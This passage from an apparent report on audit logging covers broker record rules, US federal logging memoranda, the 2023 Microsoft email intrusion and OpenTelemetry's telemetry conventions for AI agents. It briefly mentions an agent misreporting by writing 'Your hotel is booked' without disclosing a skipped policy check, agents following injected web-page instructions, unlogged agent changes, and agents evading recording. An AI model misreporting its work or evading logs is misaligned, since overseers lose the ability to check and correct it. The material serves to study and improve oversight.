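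The fines also don't measure how much the archives improved. CAT reports can include the percentage of orders that lack a match, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for messages. Estimating one would require copies of messages from clients or checks of employees' phones.

### From unalterable storage to an audit trail

Rule 17a-4 also governs how brokers store electronic records. From 1997 it required a "write once, read many" (WORM) format, such as optical disc, that nobody could overwrite or erase. As storage moved to databases and cloud services, many brokers kept one copy for daily work and another in WORM format only to satisfy the rule.

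Since 2023, brokers have been able to use an alternative to WORM storage that the SEC adopted in October 2022. They may store records in an ordinary system if it keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also allow the broker to recreate the original. If someone changes the price in a stored message from $20.15 to $20.51, a WORM system still holds the first version because nobody can overwrite it. An audit-trail system may show the new price, but it must be able to restore the old one and identify who changed it.

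Like the FDA's Part 11, the amendment specifies a result and leaves the technology open. In this case, the result is that the original record can be recovered. Brokers can adopt new storage systems without waiting for the SEC to approve each type, and those satisfied with WORM can keep it. But the result is harder to check. An examiner can fairly easily tell whether a disc is rewritable, but has to test an audit trail by changing or deleting records and trying to recover the originals.

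Neither method protects a message that never reaches the archive, whether a trader sends it on WhatsApp or an agent sends it from an unrecorded email account.

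## Event logging in US federal agencies

A record can also be missing because nobody switched on the log or paid to keep it. US government agencies had this problem during the SolarWinds breach. SolarWinds sells software that many of them used to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company in a campaign that began in September 2019, then used tampered versions of its Orion product to get into customers' networks, where they stayed for months. According to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31*, many agencies couldn't tell investigators what had happened because they lacked adequate logs.

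PolicyRisk is a secondary source, but the agencies' own reviews give it some support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 23 large civilian agencies in *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). It found that 18 of them had documented lessons from the breach, and that 14 of those 18 had identified needed improvements in areas such as event logging, auditing and software patching.

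### The 2021 memorandum

In 2021, Shalanda Young, then acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies what to log and how long to keep the logs. Officials usually call her memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), by its number, M-21-31.

Young sorted logs into four levels of criticality, from 0 for the most useful in detecting threats to 3 for the least. Level 0 alone covered many kinds of logs, including sign-ins, account changes, firewall records and every domain name lookup. An agency's tier depended on which levels it covered completely. The last column of the table gives GAO's count for August 2023, when all 23 agencies should have reached the top tier.

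| Tier | Rating | Required logs | Deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | Some of criticality 0 missing | None | 17 |
| EL1 | Basic | All of criticality 0 | 27 August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2 | Intermediate | All of criticality 0 to 2 | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3 | Advanced | All | 27 August 2023 | 3 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them quickly, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. Full copies of network traffic take up far more space, so the minimum for those was only 72 hours.

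Each entry needed a timestamp with milliseconds and a time zone, which the older syslog format lacked. Entries had to include the user's name and the command they ran only "where appropriate", so agencies could omit the two fields an investigator would probably want most.

M-21-31 also required systems to send a near-real-time alert to the people responsible for monitoring them if logging ended unexpectedly. Those people then had to find out why it had stopped.

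### Why most agencies missed the deadline

The count of 17 agencies at EL0, the bottom tier, makes the results look worse than they were. A single system that fell short kept a whole agency at EL0, and one official told GAO that his agency had met 98% of the requirements for EL1. Agencies close to EL1 therefore got the same rating as agencies that had hardly started, and an agency got no credit for improving until it had fixed its last and perhaps most difficult system.

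Money was a more basic problem. Officials at 17 agencies mentioned a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old or complicated technology, and eight needed more staff. The two-year timetable made it hard to get money for people, software licences and tools before the deadlines. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years, or extra money to hire contractors.

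The three agencies at EL3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that had begun before the memorandum, such as consolidating security operations. The National Science Foundation worked closely with its supplier of log-analysis software and bought a better licence. Those head starts suggest that the memorandum had less effect than the three successes might imply.

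GAO recommended that the agencies finish the work, but it can't fine them. No one acted as a gatekeeper, as Chrome did for certificates, so an agency at EL0 could keep running its systems as before.

### What the logs would cost to keep

One official gave GAO figures that show the scale of the problem. His agency collected just over 7 terabytes (TB) of logs a day and kept them for a year. To comply, it would have to collect 70 TB a day. If the 18 months in cold storage follow the 12 months in active storage, each day's logs stay for 2.5 years, so the amount in storage would eventually grow from

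7 × 365 = 2,555 TB

to

70 × 365 × 2.5 = 63,875 TB,

or 25 times as much. The table adds a price, assuming for illustration that a terabyte costs $20 a month in active storage and $4 in cold storage. Its last row applies the shorter retention periods that replaced M-21-31's in 2026, with the second half of the year in cold storage.

| Case | Active storage | Cold storage | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
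| 7 TB a day, kept for a year | 2,555 TB | None | $0.6 million |
| 70 TB a day under M-21-31 | 25,550 TB | 38,325 TB | $8.0 million |
| 70 TB a day under the 2026 minimum | 12,775 TB | 12,775 TB | $3.7 million |

Real prices vary, but in this example recording ten times as much data adds more to the cost than keeping it longer, and the 2026 periods would cut this agency's storage bill by more than half. The bill doesn't include the software and staff needed to use the logs. One agency expected to need a team three times as large to handle the extra data.

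Most companies that run AI agents would have much less log data to store. Another agency told GAO that it collected over 13 billion log entries a day in almost 15 TB, or roughly 1,150 bytes per entry. A company whose agents produced a million such entries a day would fill less than half a terabyte a year. Even if each entry were 100 times longer, to include the text that the model read and wrote, a year's entries would take up about 42 TB and cost $840 a month to store at the assumed active price. The cost of storage alone would therefore be a weak reason for that company not to keep a log, although securing and reviewing the log would cost more.

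### The 2026 replacement

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, with immediate effect. Russell Vought, OMB's director, acknowledged that M-21-31 had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but wrote that some requirements, such as keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network also reported, in *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), that agencies had needed new tools, including AI, to understand the data they collected.

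The new memorandum replaces the long list of required logs with a shorter list of tasks the logs must make possible. The first is determining which identity performed an operation, so the field that Young required only "where appropriate" is now part of the minimum. Logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. However, the memorandum's scoring scheme requires only three months of searchable logs at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, so an agency could meet that deadline and still fall short of the six-month minimum.

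The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, had until 20 August 2026 to publish detailed guidance. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of the guidance's publication, or by early July 2027 if CISA met that deadline. One analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned the decision to cancel the old rules before all the new ones were in place.

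Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency that is 98% finished will no longer look the same as one that has done nothing. Within a system, the lowest score still determines the level. One score measures the share of the system's devices and software that appear in a central inventory, and another measures the share of that inventory with the required logs. Multiplying the two shares gives the minimum share of all the system's devices and software that must have those logs.

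| Level | In the inventory | Inventory with logs | All assets with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The inventory gives the agency a second record to check its logs against, but it also lets the agency game its score. Suppose a system has 100 machines, of which 90 are in the inventory and 70 of those have logs. Logs cover 78% of the inventory, enough only for Level 1. If the agency drops ten machines without logs from the inventory, coverage rises to 70 out of 80, or 88%. The inventory still includes 80% of the machines, so the system reaches Level 2 on both coverage scores without logging anything new.

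### How the State Department noticed a theft of email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email in Microsoft's cloud. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major breaches. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, and reports that the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

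The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, which work like temporary passes to an account. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft's systems treated the intruders as legitimate users.

The State Department noticed the intruders through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program reads items in a mailbox. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. They could have been harmless, as earlier ones had been, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

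At the time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence wasn't enough by itself. The board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail because it was so large, whereas the State Department had spent three years learning what unusual access looked like.

The Commerce Department didn't have the licence. Microsoft told it about the breach on 23 June and switched on the extra logging, which captured only new activity. Microsoft had never collected the missing history, so it couldn't sell or give it to Commerce. It shared parts of other logs, which moved the date of the first known access to Commerce's data from 21 June back to 6 June. British investigators had the same problem and couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

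M-21-31 should have prevented this. Young had put Microsoft's audit logs "w/ Advanced Audit Features", an earlier name for the premium product, at criticality 0, so agencies needed them by August 2022. A year after that deadline, Commerce and the State Department were both at EL0, or "not effective", even though State had caught the intruders and Commerce had missed them. They had the same rating because the tiers mostly measured how completely an agency kept its logs, rather than how well its staff could use the ones they had.

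Microsoft's own records also had gaps. When the board finished its review, the company had no log that showed the theft of the key and still didn't know how or when the group had obtained it. The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

### What Microsoft made free

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to give customers with standard licences more of its premium logs at no extra cost. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* listed detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of data. Microsoft would also keep standard customers' logs for 180 days instead of 90. It said the rollout to businesses and governments worldwide would begin that September.

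Microsoft delivered the longer retention quickly, but the email log, MailItemsAccessed, took longer. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes a security architect who wrote in October that MailItemsAccessed would not arrive until September 2024. The first 11 logs, released in November 2023, covered Microsoft's video service and its internal social network. Microsoft released MailItemsAccessed to standard customers as a public preview in May 2024, eleven months after the State Department's alert, and announced it in *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024).

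The free log could still take work to set up. Microsoft enabled it by default, except for mailboxes whose audit settings an administrator had changed. Administrators also had to run a command for every standard user before the new records would upload correctly, even if the setting already looked right. A small organisation could easily have believed, wrongly, that it had the log.

The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed an industry-wide minimum standard under which all access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud provider itself, would produce logs that the customer could read for at least six months at no extra charge. That would help customers who can't predict which logs they will need, but providers would probably recover some of the cost through the basic price.

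A cheaper compromise might be for the provider to collect the records for every customer and charge only for access. Commerce could then have bought its past records after the breach. But the provider would have strong bargaining power over a customer in an emergency, and would have to store records that most customers never ask for.

### When logging fails silently

Customers who had the right logs could still lose them. From 2 to 19 September 2024, a bug kept some of Microsoft's internal monitoring programs from uploading log data properly. Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by Business Insider, that the bug hadn't interrupted any service and had "only affected the collection of log events". The problem lasted until 3 October for some services, according to a preliminary review quoted by CISO2CISO. The affected products included Microsoft Entra, which records sign-ins.

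BeyondMachines' *Microsoft reports losing part of its enterprise customers' security logs* attributes the fault to an update meant to fix a limit in the logging service. Microsoft reversed a service change and said the problem was unrelated to any attack. It also said it had notified every affected customer, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified.

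People notice an ordinary outage because they can't do their work. Here, email and sign-ins worked normally, and the logs were only "partially incomplete". A customer searching for a suspicious sign-in on 10 September might have found nothing, either because there had been none or because the record was lost. M-21-31's alert for logging that stops might not have helped, since a log that loses some entries keeps running. Syslog's newer format allows numbered entries, which would reveal such gaps if the program that created the entries numbered them before the upload. Vought's minimum requirements don't explicitly mention alerts for logging failures.

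### Logs of AI agents

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents, has had a similar problem. Datadog Security Labs changed some of an agent's settings and found that Microsoft 365's activity logs had not recorded all the changes, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged activities. An attacker could have altered an agent through one of the unlogged settings without leaving a record where the customer would expect to find it. Datadog reported the problem to Microsoft.

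This test covered changes to the agents themselves, not the actions they took. For actions, Microsoft's 2024 list of free logs gives standard customers a record when someone or something retrieves a Teams chat, but arishojaswi lists a field called `AppAccessContext` as a premium extra. Judging by its name, the field describes the application that accessed the chat. If so, it could help an investigator tell whether a person opened the chat or an agent did so using that person's account. A customer with a standard licence would have to work that out some other way.

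## OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Microsoft and other companies each decide what their own products log about agents. The closest thing to a shared vocabulary is OpenTelemetry's set of semantic conventions for generative AI, whose attribute names start with `gen_ai.`. They cover calls to language models, the tools an agent uses and the agent's whole job. Their main purpose is to help developers debug AI software and track its costs, so they have many fields about model usage and almost none about permission.

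### From model calls to agents

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime. By then, several monitoring projects had invented their own names for the data they recorded. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists OpenLLMetry, OpenInference and Langtrace among them, and describes the first versions of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions, from mid-2024, as sparse, with nothing for tools or agents.

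The group began with model calls. It wanted different libraries to use the same format for the model's name, the duration and the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers usually charge). For agents, it started from a definition in a Google white paper. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, a blog post from 2025, explains that a common format would keep companies from depending on one vendor, and that developers could feed the records into evaluation tools to improve their agents. These are good reasons for a developer to emit the data, but neither requires records that would convince an outsider.

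### One booking as a trace

An agent trace mostly consists of three kinds of span. An `invoke_agent` span covers a job that someone gives the agent, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. For the hotel in Lisbon, the trace might look like this:

```
invoke_agent TripAgent
    gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
    gen_ai.provider.name = openai
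    gen_ai.agent.name = TripAgent
    gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_881

    chat example-model
        gen_ai.operation.name = chat
        gen_ai.provider.name = openai
        gen_ai.request.model = example-model
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1480
        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 36
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]

    execute_tool book_hotel
        gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
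        gen_ai.tool.name = book_hotel

    chat example-model
        gen_ai.operation.name = chat
        gen_ai.provider.name = openai
        gen_ai.request.model = example-model
        gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1710
        gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 95
        gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The first model call ends with the reason `tool_calls` because the model outputs a tool call. The agent's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The model then writes a reply to Maria and stops. The second call has more input tokens because it includes the earlier conversation and the tool's result.

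The hotel tool may run on another company's server. Agents often reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent and the server used to produce two unconnected traces. Version 1.39 of the conventions added spans for both sides, and if both also pass on the traceparent header, the server's span appears beneath the agent's.

Support for passing trace context is uneven. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code can send the trace context header to MCP servers over the web and to Anthropic's own models, but doesn't send it to other model providers. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents each write a separate log. The agents don't pass the trace context to each other, so an engineer has to join the logs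 to follow a request from one agent to the next. All five agents belong to the same system, so distrust between companies can't be the reason they don't pass it.

### What a span must contain

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the attributes of an `invoke_agent` span into four requirement levels. The April 2026 text lists 32 attributes:

| Level | When to fill it in | Attributes | Examples |
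|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | 2 | Operation name, provider name |
| Conditionally required | If a stated condition holds | 12 | Agent's identifier, name and version; type of error |
| Recommended | By default, if practical | 14 | Token counts, the model that answered |
| Opt-in | Only if the user switches it on | 4 | Messages to and from the model, system instructions |

A span can therefore conform with only these two attributes:

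```
gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
gen_ai.provider.name = openai
```

Such a span is more useful than the syslog message with six missing values, because it also has a start time, an end time and a trace ID. But it shows only that somebody ran some agent. Even the provider field may be wrong, because it reflects the recording software's "best knowledge". Many companies offer models through an interface that works like OpenAI's, and the software may be unable to identify which company is responding.

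OpenTelemetry requires the agent's identifier "if applicable", without explaining further. Its example, `asst_5j66UpCpwteGg4YSxUnt7lPY`, looks like the ID of an assistant set up by a developer, which many users could share. The per-session IDs that Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed would distinguish Maria's booking from anyone else's, but this ID wouldn't. The conversation ID comes closer to doing that, and software has to include it when it's available.

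None of the 32 attributes identifies the user. Software can add one, as Claude Code does with `user.id`. But Anthropic warns against relying on it when a team shares Claude in a chat channel. Claude then acts under the organisation's shared identity, so the user attributes don't reliably show who gave the instruction.

### Why prompts are opt-in

Software leaves prompts and replies out of traces by default, mainly to protect privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that they are "likely to contain sensitive information". If they were recorded, anyone with access to the traces could read them, and a company may give that access to many engineers who have no legitimate reason to read customers' messages.

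Size is another reason. The attribute `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the conversation that the model received, so each new call repeats the earlier messages. If an agent makes n calls and each adds s kilobytes to the conversation, recording every input takes

s × n(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes.

If each call adds 5 KB to the conversation and its record repeats everything before it, the records of 20 calls take up 1,050 KB, although the conversation itself is only 100 KB. The records of 200 calls take up about 100 MB, for a conversation of 1 MB. Agents that summarise old messages would need less space. OpenTelemetry also recommends leaving out the definitions of the agent's tools by default, because they can be large.

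According to Greptime, the software can leave this content out, put it in the span, or store it elsewhere and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the third option for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data. A company can then restrict access to the text and delete it on a different schedule from the span, and could store each message once. The drawback for an auditor is that the company may delete the text while keeping the span, so the link no longer works.

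By default, the Lisbon trace shows that the agent used `book_hotel`, but not the hotel, dates, price or Maria's request. An auditor couldn't tell whether the agent followed her instructions or those on a malicious web page it had read. Recording everything would solve this, but it would make the traces the valuable target for thieves that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warned about.

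### Renamed fields and old defaults

The conventions have changed with every recent release:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New way to record conversations; `gen_ai.system` becomes `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| 1.38 | Results of quality evaluations; tool definitions |
| 1.39 | MCP |
| 1.40 | Document retrieval; tokens read from a cache |
| 1.41 | Tool's name required in the span's name; predefined workflows |
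| 1.42 | Definitions move to a separate repository |

Version 1.37 made the most disruptive changes. Earlier versions produced a separate event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. The new version puts the messages into three attributes, one each for the system instructions, the input and the output. OpenTelemetry has also moved some provider-specific names out of the `gen_ai.` group, so `gen_ai.openai.response.service_tier` is now `openai.response.service_tier`.

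OpenTelemetry tried to protect existing users much as it had with HTTP. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep emitting the old names by default. A user who wants the new names sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, and the software then stops emitting the old ones. The notice lists no equivalent of HTTP's `http/dup` setting, which sent both sets of names so that users could convert their dashboards gradually.

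Some projects emit both sets of names anyway. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions* sets out a plan for an AI module of Drupal, open-source software for running websites. The module would send both `provider` and `gen_ai.provider.name` until its next major version. It would also keep token counts of zero, so readers can tell them from missing counts, and omit operation types that the conventions don't list.

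The old names could stay in use for a long time. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's own Python library still defaulted to names derived from version 1.28, according to Groves, who works for the monitoring company Datadog. Groves also warns that language models tend to write telemetry code with the old names, because most existing code uses them.

### Stable or still in development?

OpenTelemetry gives the status of its generative AI conventions as "Development" in both the April text on agents and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Under the project's rules, that means they can change without much warning. Greptime also describes all of them as still in development in May 2026, but OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, calls those for chat and embeddings "mature".

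OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for its AI conventions on 5 May 2026, and by late May the repository had 123 open issues (OpenTelemetry, 2026). OpenTelemetry moved the conventions there in June, and its *Moved* notice says the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) explains that the move lets the AI conventions develop on their own schedule. On 21 August the repository still marked them as in development and had no official release.

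Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), a report from a security vendor, found that all 188 stability labels in the new repository were "development". The only stable attributes on these spans, `error.type`, `server.address` and `server.port`, came from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The repository had received 80 sets of changes in the previous 60 days. It had no release, so a company that wants to show which version it followed has to identify the repository's exact state on a particular day.

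### What the software actually emits

In May 2026, Groves ranked libraries and frameworks by how well they followed the conventions and found large differences. Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework followed the newer conventions closely. Adapters for OpenInference and Langfuse replaced the standard names with their own. Spring AI used the right names but sent every value as text, so a system that receives a token count of "42" has to convert it to a number before adding it to others. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans. Groves jokingly calls the ranking "totally objective" and gives no scoring method, but the specific faults are easy to check. Groves recommends tools for this, including OpenTelemetry's Weaver, which can compare a program's attributes with the official list.

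Kovrr collected telemetry from five agents (Claude Code, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI) in six sessions on the same task. The share of span attributes with standard `gen_ai.` names ranged from 5% to 100%. One agent recorded its input tokens as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and another as `input_tokens`. A search for the standard name would miss the second agent's data without producing an error.

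This test was small, and the company that ran it sells a product for combining agent telemetry with other records, so the company has an interest in showing that telemetry alone isn't enough. The percentages are also a poor measure of how useful each agent's records are. Copilot followed the conventions most closely, but it was the only one of the five agents that didn't record approvals.

Four of the five agents recorded the commands they ran and the output. Kovrr points out that network monitoring wouldn't capture these, because it picks up only encrypted traffic to the model. Codex produced 2.7 MB of telemetry for a four-step task. Storing the records of a million such tasks would cost $54 a month at the rate assumed earlier for federal logs, $20 per terabyte a month, though monitoring services usually charge much more.

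Much of the useful data is in logs, not traces. *Agent Observability for Codex CLI Pipelines* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that Codex sends logs, traces and metrics through separate pipelines. Approvals of tool use appear in the logs, so a company that collects only traces could miss them. Vaughan's sample configuration leaves out users' prompts.

Anthropic's documentation describes similar privacy defaults. Tracing in Claude Code is off unless someone enables it, and even then the spans leave out prompts, tool input details and file contents. Each tool use has one span for the wait for a permission decision and another for the execution. If someone approved a long, risky command after half a second, a reviewer might reasonably suspect that the person hadn't read it.

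When Claude Code shortens a long text, it adds an attribute with the original length, so the reader knows that something is missing. A syslog receiver isn't required to mark a long message it has cut off. A failed tool call produces an error on the execution span but not the event that would contain its output, so a reviewer may know that a command failed without being able to see what it returned.

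Documentation isn't always a reliable guide to what an agent exports. Kovrr tested a claim that Copilot would disable export if the connection was unencrypted, and found that Copilot sent 407 KB anyway, including prompts. Claude Cowork recorded prompts in one version of the app but removed them in another, under the same administrator settings. Both products may have changed since August. A deployer that needs particular records, or needs to keep them private, should check what reaches its collector.

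### Approval, delegated authority and policy

Kovrr searched all 63 `gen_ai.` attributes and four `mcp.` attributes and found none about approval, consent, permission or a human decision. The four agents that record approvals use their own names for them. Gemini CLI also distinguishes approval by a person from automatic approval, which would help keep the "approved by user" field meaningful. A company that kept only the standard attributes would discard this information.

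The closest thing in the MCP conventions is the `elicitation/create` method, which OpenTelemetry's *MCP* describes as a request from a server for more information from the user. If the hotel's server asked Maria to choose a room, a span could record the request, but none of the four MCP attributes would hold her answer.

Traces that follow the conventions also don't record delegated authority. Suppose Maria lets TripAgent spend €600 on the trip, and TripAgent passes the hotel booking to a second agent with a limit of €300. The trace would have one `invoke_agent` span inside the other, but it would look the same if the second agent had a limit of €3,000 or none. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) likewise points out that a trace can contain every call and still not show which actions fell under a particular delegation.

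Sharma and Shah propose sending a delegation identifier, the user's original goal and any policy obligations with each call. An agent could never delegate more authority than it had. The proposal is only architectural and leaves much of the detail to later documents. It would also give every company involved more information about Maria.

Software could record a policy decision with the event `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which has fields for a score, a label (such as "within budget") and an explanation. But OpenTelemetry designed the event for judging the quality of answers, and Wang doesn't list a field for whether the check stopped the action. An auditor would want to know whether a check blocked a €900 booking or only gave it a low score after the agent had paid.

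OpenTelemetry's users have noticed some of these gaps. Kovrr reports that a proposal for conventions on agents' tasks, actions and teams had been open since August 2025, with no code attached. A similar proposal from February 2025, to add AI events to the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security logs, closed without anyone taking it on.

*Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would require more than OpenTelemetry does. Wang, Liu and colleagues work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Under their draft, software in the agent's environment must record the parameters, result, status and number of retries of every tool call. Gateways, which the agent's traffic passes through, must record the agent, the model and the customer organisation. But the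 draft also requires gateways to support sampling, so a conforming system could still discard most of its records. The draft is a first version, and the IETF hasn't adopted it.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 26(6) of the AI Act, which Kovrr cites, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum that Article 19 sets for providers. After the postponement, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, although Kovrr writes that regulation "now asks for" such records. Many coding agents will probably never fall under these duties, because they aren't high-risk.

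A deployer could use OpenTelemetry to record events, but following the conventions wouldn't show that it had complied with the law. A span with only an operation name and a provider name would do little to help anyone spot risks or monitor the system, two of the purposes Article 12 names. The conventions also don't set a retention period, so whether logs are kept for the six months depends on how the deployer configures its storage.

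Article 12's list of minimum contents for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, is still a useful test of what OpenTelemetry covers:

| Required in a biometric system's log | Closest OpenTelemetry field | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | The span's start and end times | Part of every span |
| Database used for the comparison | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Required "if applicable" |
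| Input that led to a match | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| People who verified the result | None | None |

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents have no field for the person who approved an action, though for many agents that field would matter most. If a company requires a staff member to approve large purchases, a log that omits the approver can't show whether the company followed that rule.

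Technical standards could fill in some of what the law leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on AI system logging, covers which events to log and how to describe them. It could complement OpenTelemetry. For example, an ISO standard could require a log to identify the person who approved an action, and OpenTelemetry could provide a common name for that field and a way to send it.

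Companies already sell software that links telemetry to the law. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) present a platform from their company, Algen.AI, in *TRACCIA*. It turns OpenTelemetry records into evidence for Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), among others. The platform fingerprints the records so that later changes are detectable. As with signed syslog, this protects what the software recorded but doesn't show that the software recorded everything. The paper gives `llm.prompt` as an example of a standard attribute, although OpenTelemetry's names start with `gen_ai.`.

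### Why the software around the model should write the record

When an agent finishes a job, the model usually writes a message about what it did, but the message may leave things out. Suppose TripAgent looks for Maria's company travel policy, can't find the file and books a hotel anyway. The model then writes, "Your hotel is booked." The message is true, but Maria doesn't learn from it that the agent never checked the policy. The trace includes the failure whatever the model writes, because the software that runs the tools creates a span for the attempt to open the file and fills in its `error.type`. The conventions require this attribute when an operation ends in an error, and it is one of the few that OpenTelemetry has already made stable.

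A span shows that a tool call failed only if the tool reports the failure as an error. If the tool instead returns "no such file" as an ordinary result, the span looks like a success, and a reviewer would need the tool's output to see the problem. That is a good reason to keep the output of important tool calls, at least in restricted storage, even if the company doesn't record every conversation.

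Kovrr is more sceptical of agent telemetry. It suggests judging any record by who controls the software that writes it, whether the record is complete, and whether it shows an attempt or an outcome. Agent telemetry does badly on these tests. AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in its cloud, does well because Amazon's own systems write it and it includes whether they allowed a request. But even CloudTrail doesn't record access to individual stored files unless the customer pays extra.

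Kovrr treats the model and the software around it as one party, which seems too harsh for a case like the missing travel policy, where the model wrote the incomplete message and a separate program recorded the error. The criticism is fairer if the concern is the deployer, which chooses and configures both. None of Kovrr's sessions involved an agent that tried to avoid being recorded, so the test doesn't show how reliable the records would be if one did.

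The difference between an attempt and an outcome matters even if everyone is honest. A successful `book_hotel` span shows that the tool returned without an error, but the reservation may not exist. The hotel's own system would show whether it does. Wang notes that a gateway between an agent and its models can record only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss a tool running on the agent's own machine. Comparing the gateway's records with those from the agent's software could therefore reveal gaps in either. The Chinese draft requires both to use the same trace ID, which would make the comparison much easier.

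Kovrr describes practical limits on comparing records. Both records must still exist, so if a deployer keeps its agent logs for six months and its cloud provider keeps its own for 90 days, an investigator can compare only the most recent 90 days. The records also need a common identifier. If ten agents share one account, an investigator can use the provider's log to trace an action to those ten, but not to the one responsible.

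## Designing a voluntary record of agent activity

A new standard could fill gaps in OpenTelemetry's conventions, such as the lack of a field for approvals, but adoption would be voluntary, at least at first. Suppose a hotel-booking site wants to use the standard to record what its customer service agent does. The agent can issue refunds. A customer named Maria cancels a room in Lisbon and asks for her €120 back, and the agent refunds her through a payment service.

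Refunds are a good place to start because the site's operator loses money when the agent pays out wrongly, and so already has a reason to want an accurate record. The payment service also records each refund, so an outsider can check the agent's log against those records.

### What makes a protocol spread

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF on design, has published several documents on why some protocols spread and others don't. One of them, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), compares eight cases. The most important early factors were that a protocol met a real need and that people could adopt it one at a time, with some benefit to the first adopters. Adoption was easiest where the people who did the work also got the benefit.

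Good design mattered much less to whether a protocol spread. WEP, an early way to encrypt Wi-Fi, had serious flaws, but it spread because any network's owner could switch it on alone and there was no alternative. Multicast, a way to send one stream to many receivers, used bandwidth efficiently, but it failed to spread between networks because every router on the path had to support it, while applications got most of the benefit.

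Free code often mattered more than technical quality in getting a standard adopted. Many people credit it for the success of IPv4, the internet's main addressing protocol, over IPX, a rival that was arguably better designed. This suggests publishing a free library for agent records along with the specification, or even before it.

Thaler and Aboba included only enough cases to justify their conclusions, so their comparison is closer to experienced judgement than to a test. It also covers protocols that connect computers, where nobody gains by sending empty messages.

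### Why unused extension points fail

A new standard will eventually need fields that nobody has thought of yet, but too much flexibility can limit its adoption. *Design Considerations for Protocol Extensions* (Carpenter, Aboba and Cheshire, 2012) repeats an observation from the email standard that protocols tend to spread when they have few options and remain obscure when they have many.

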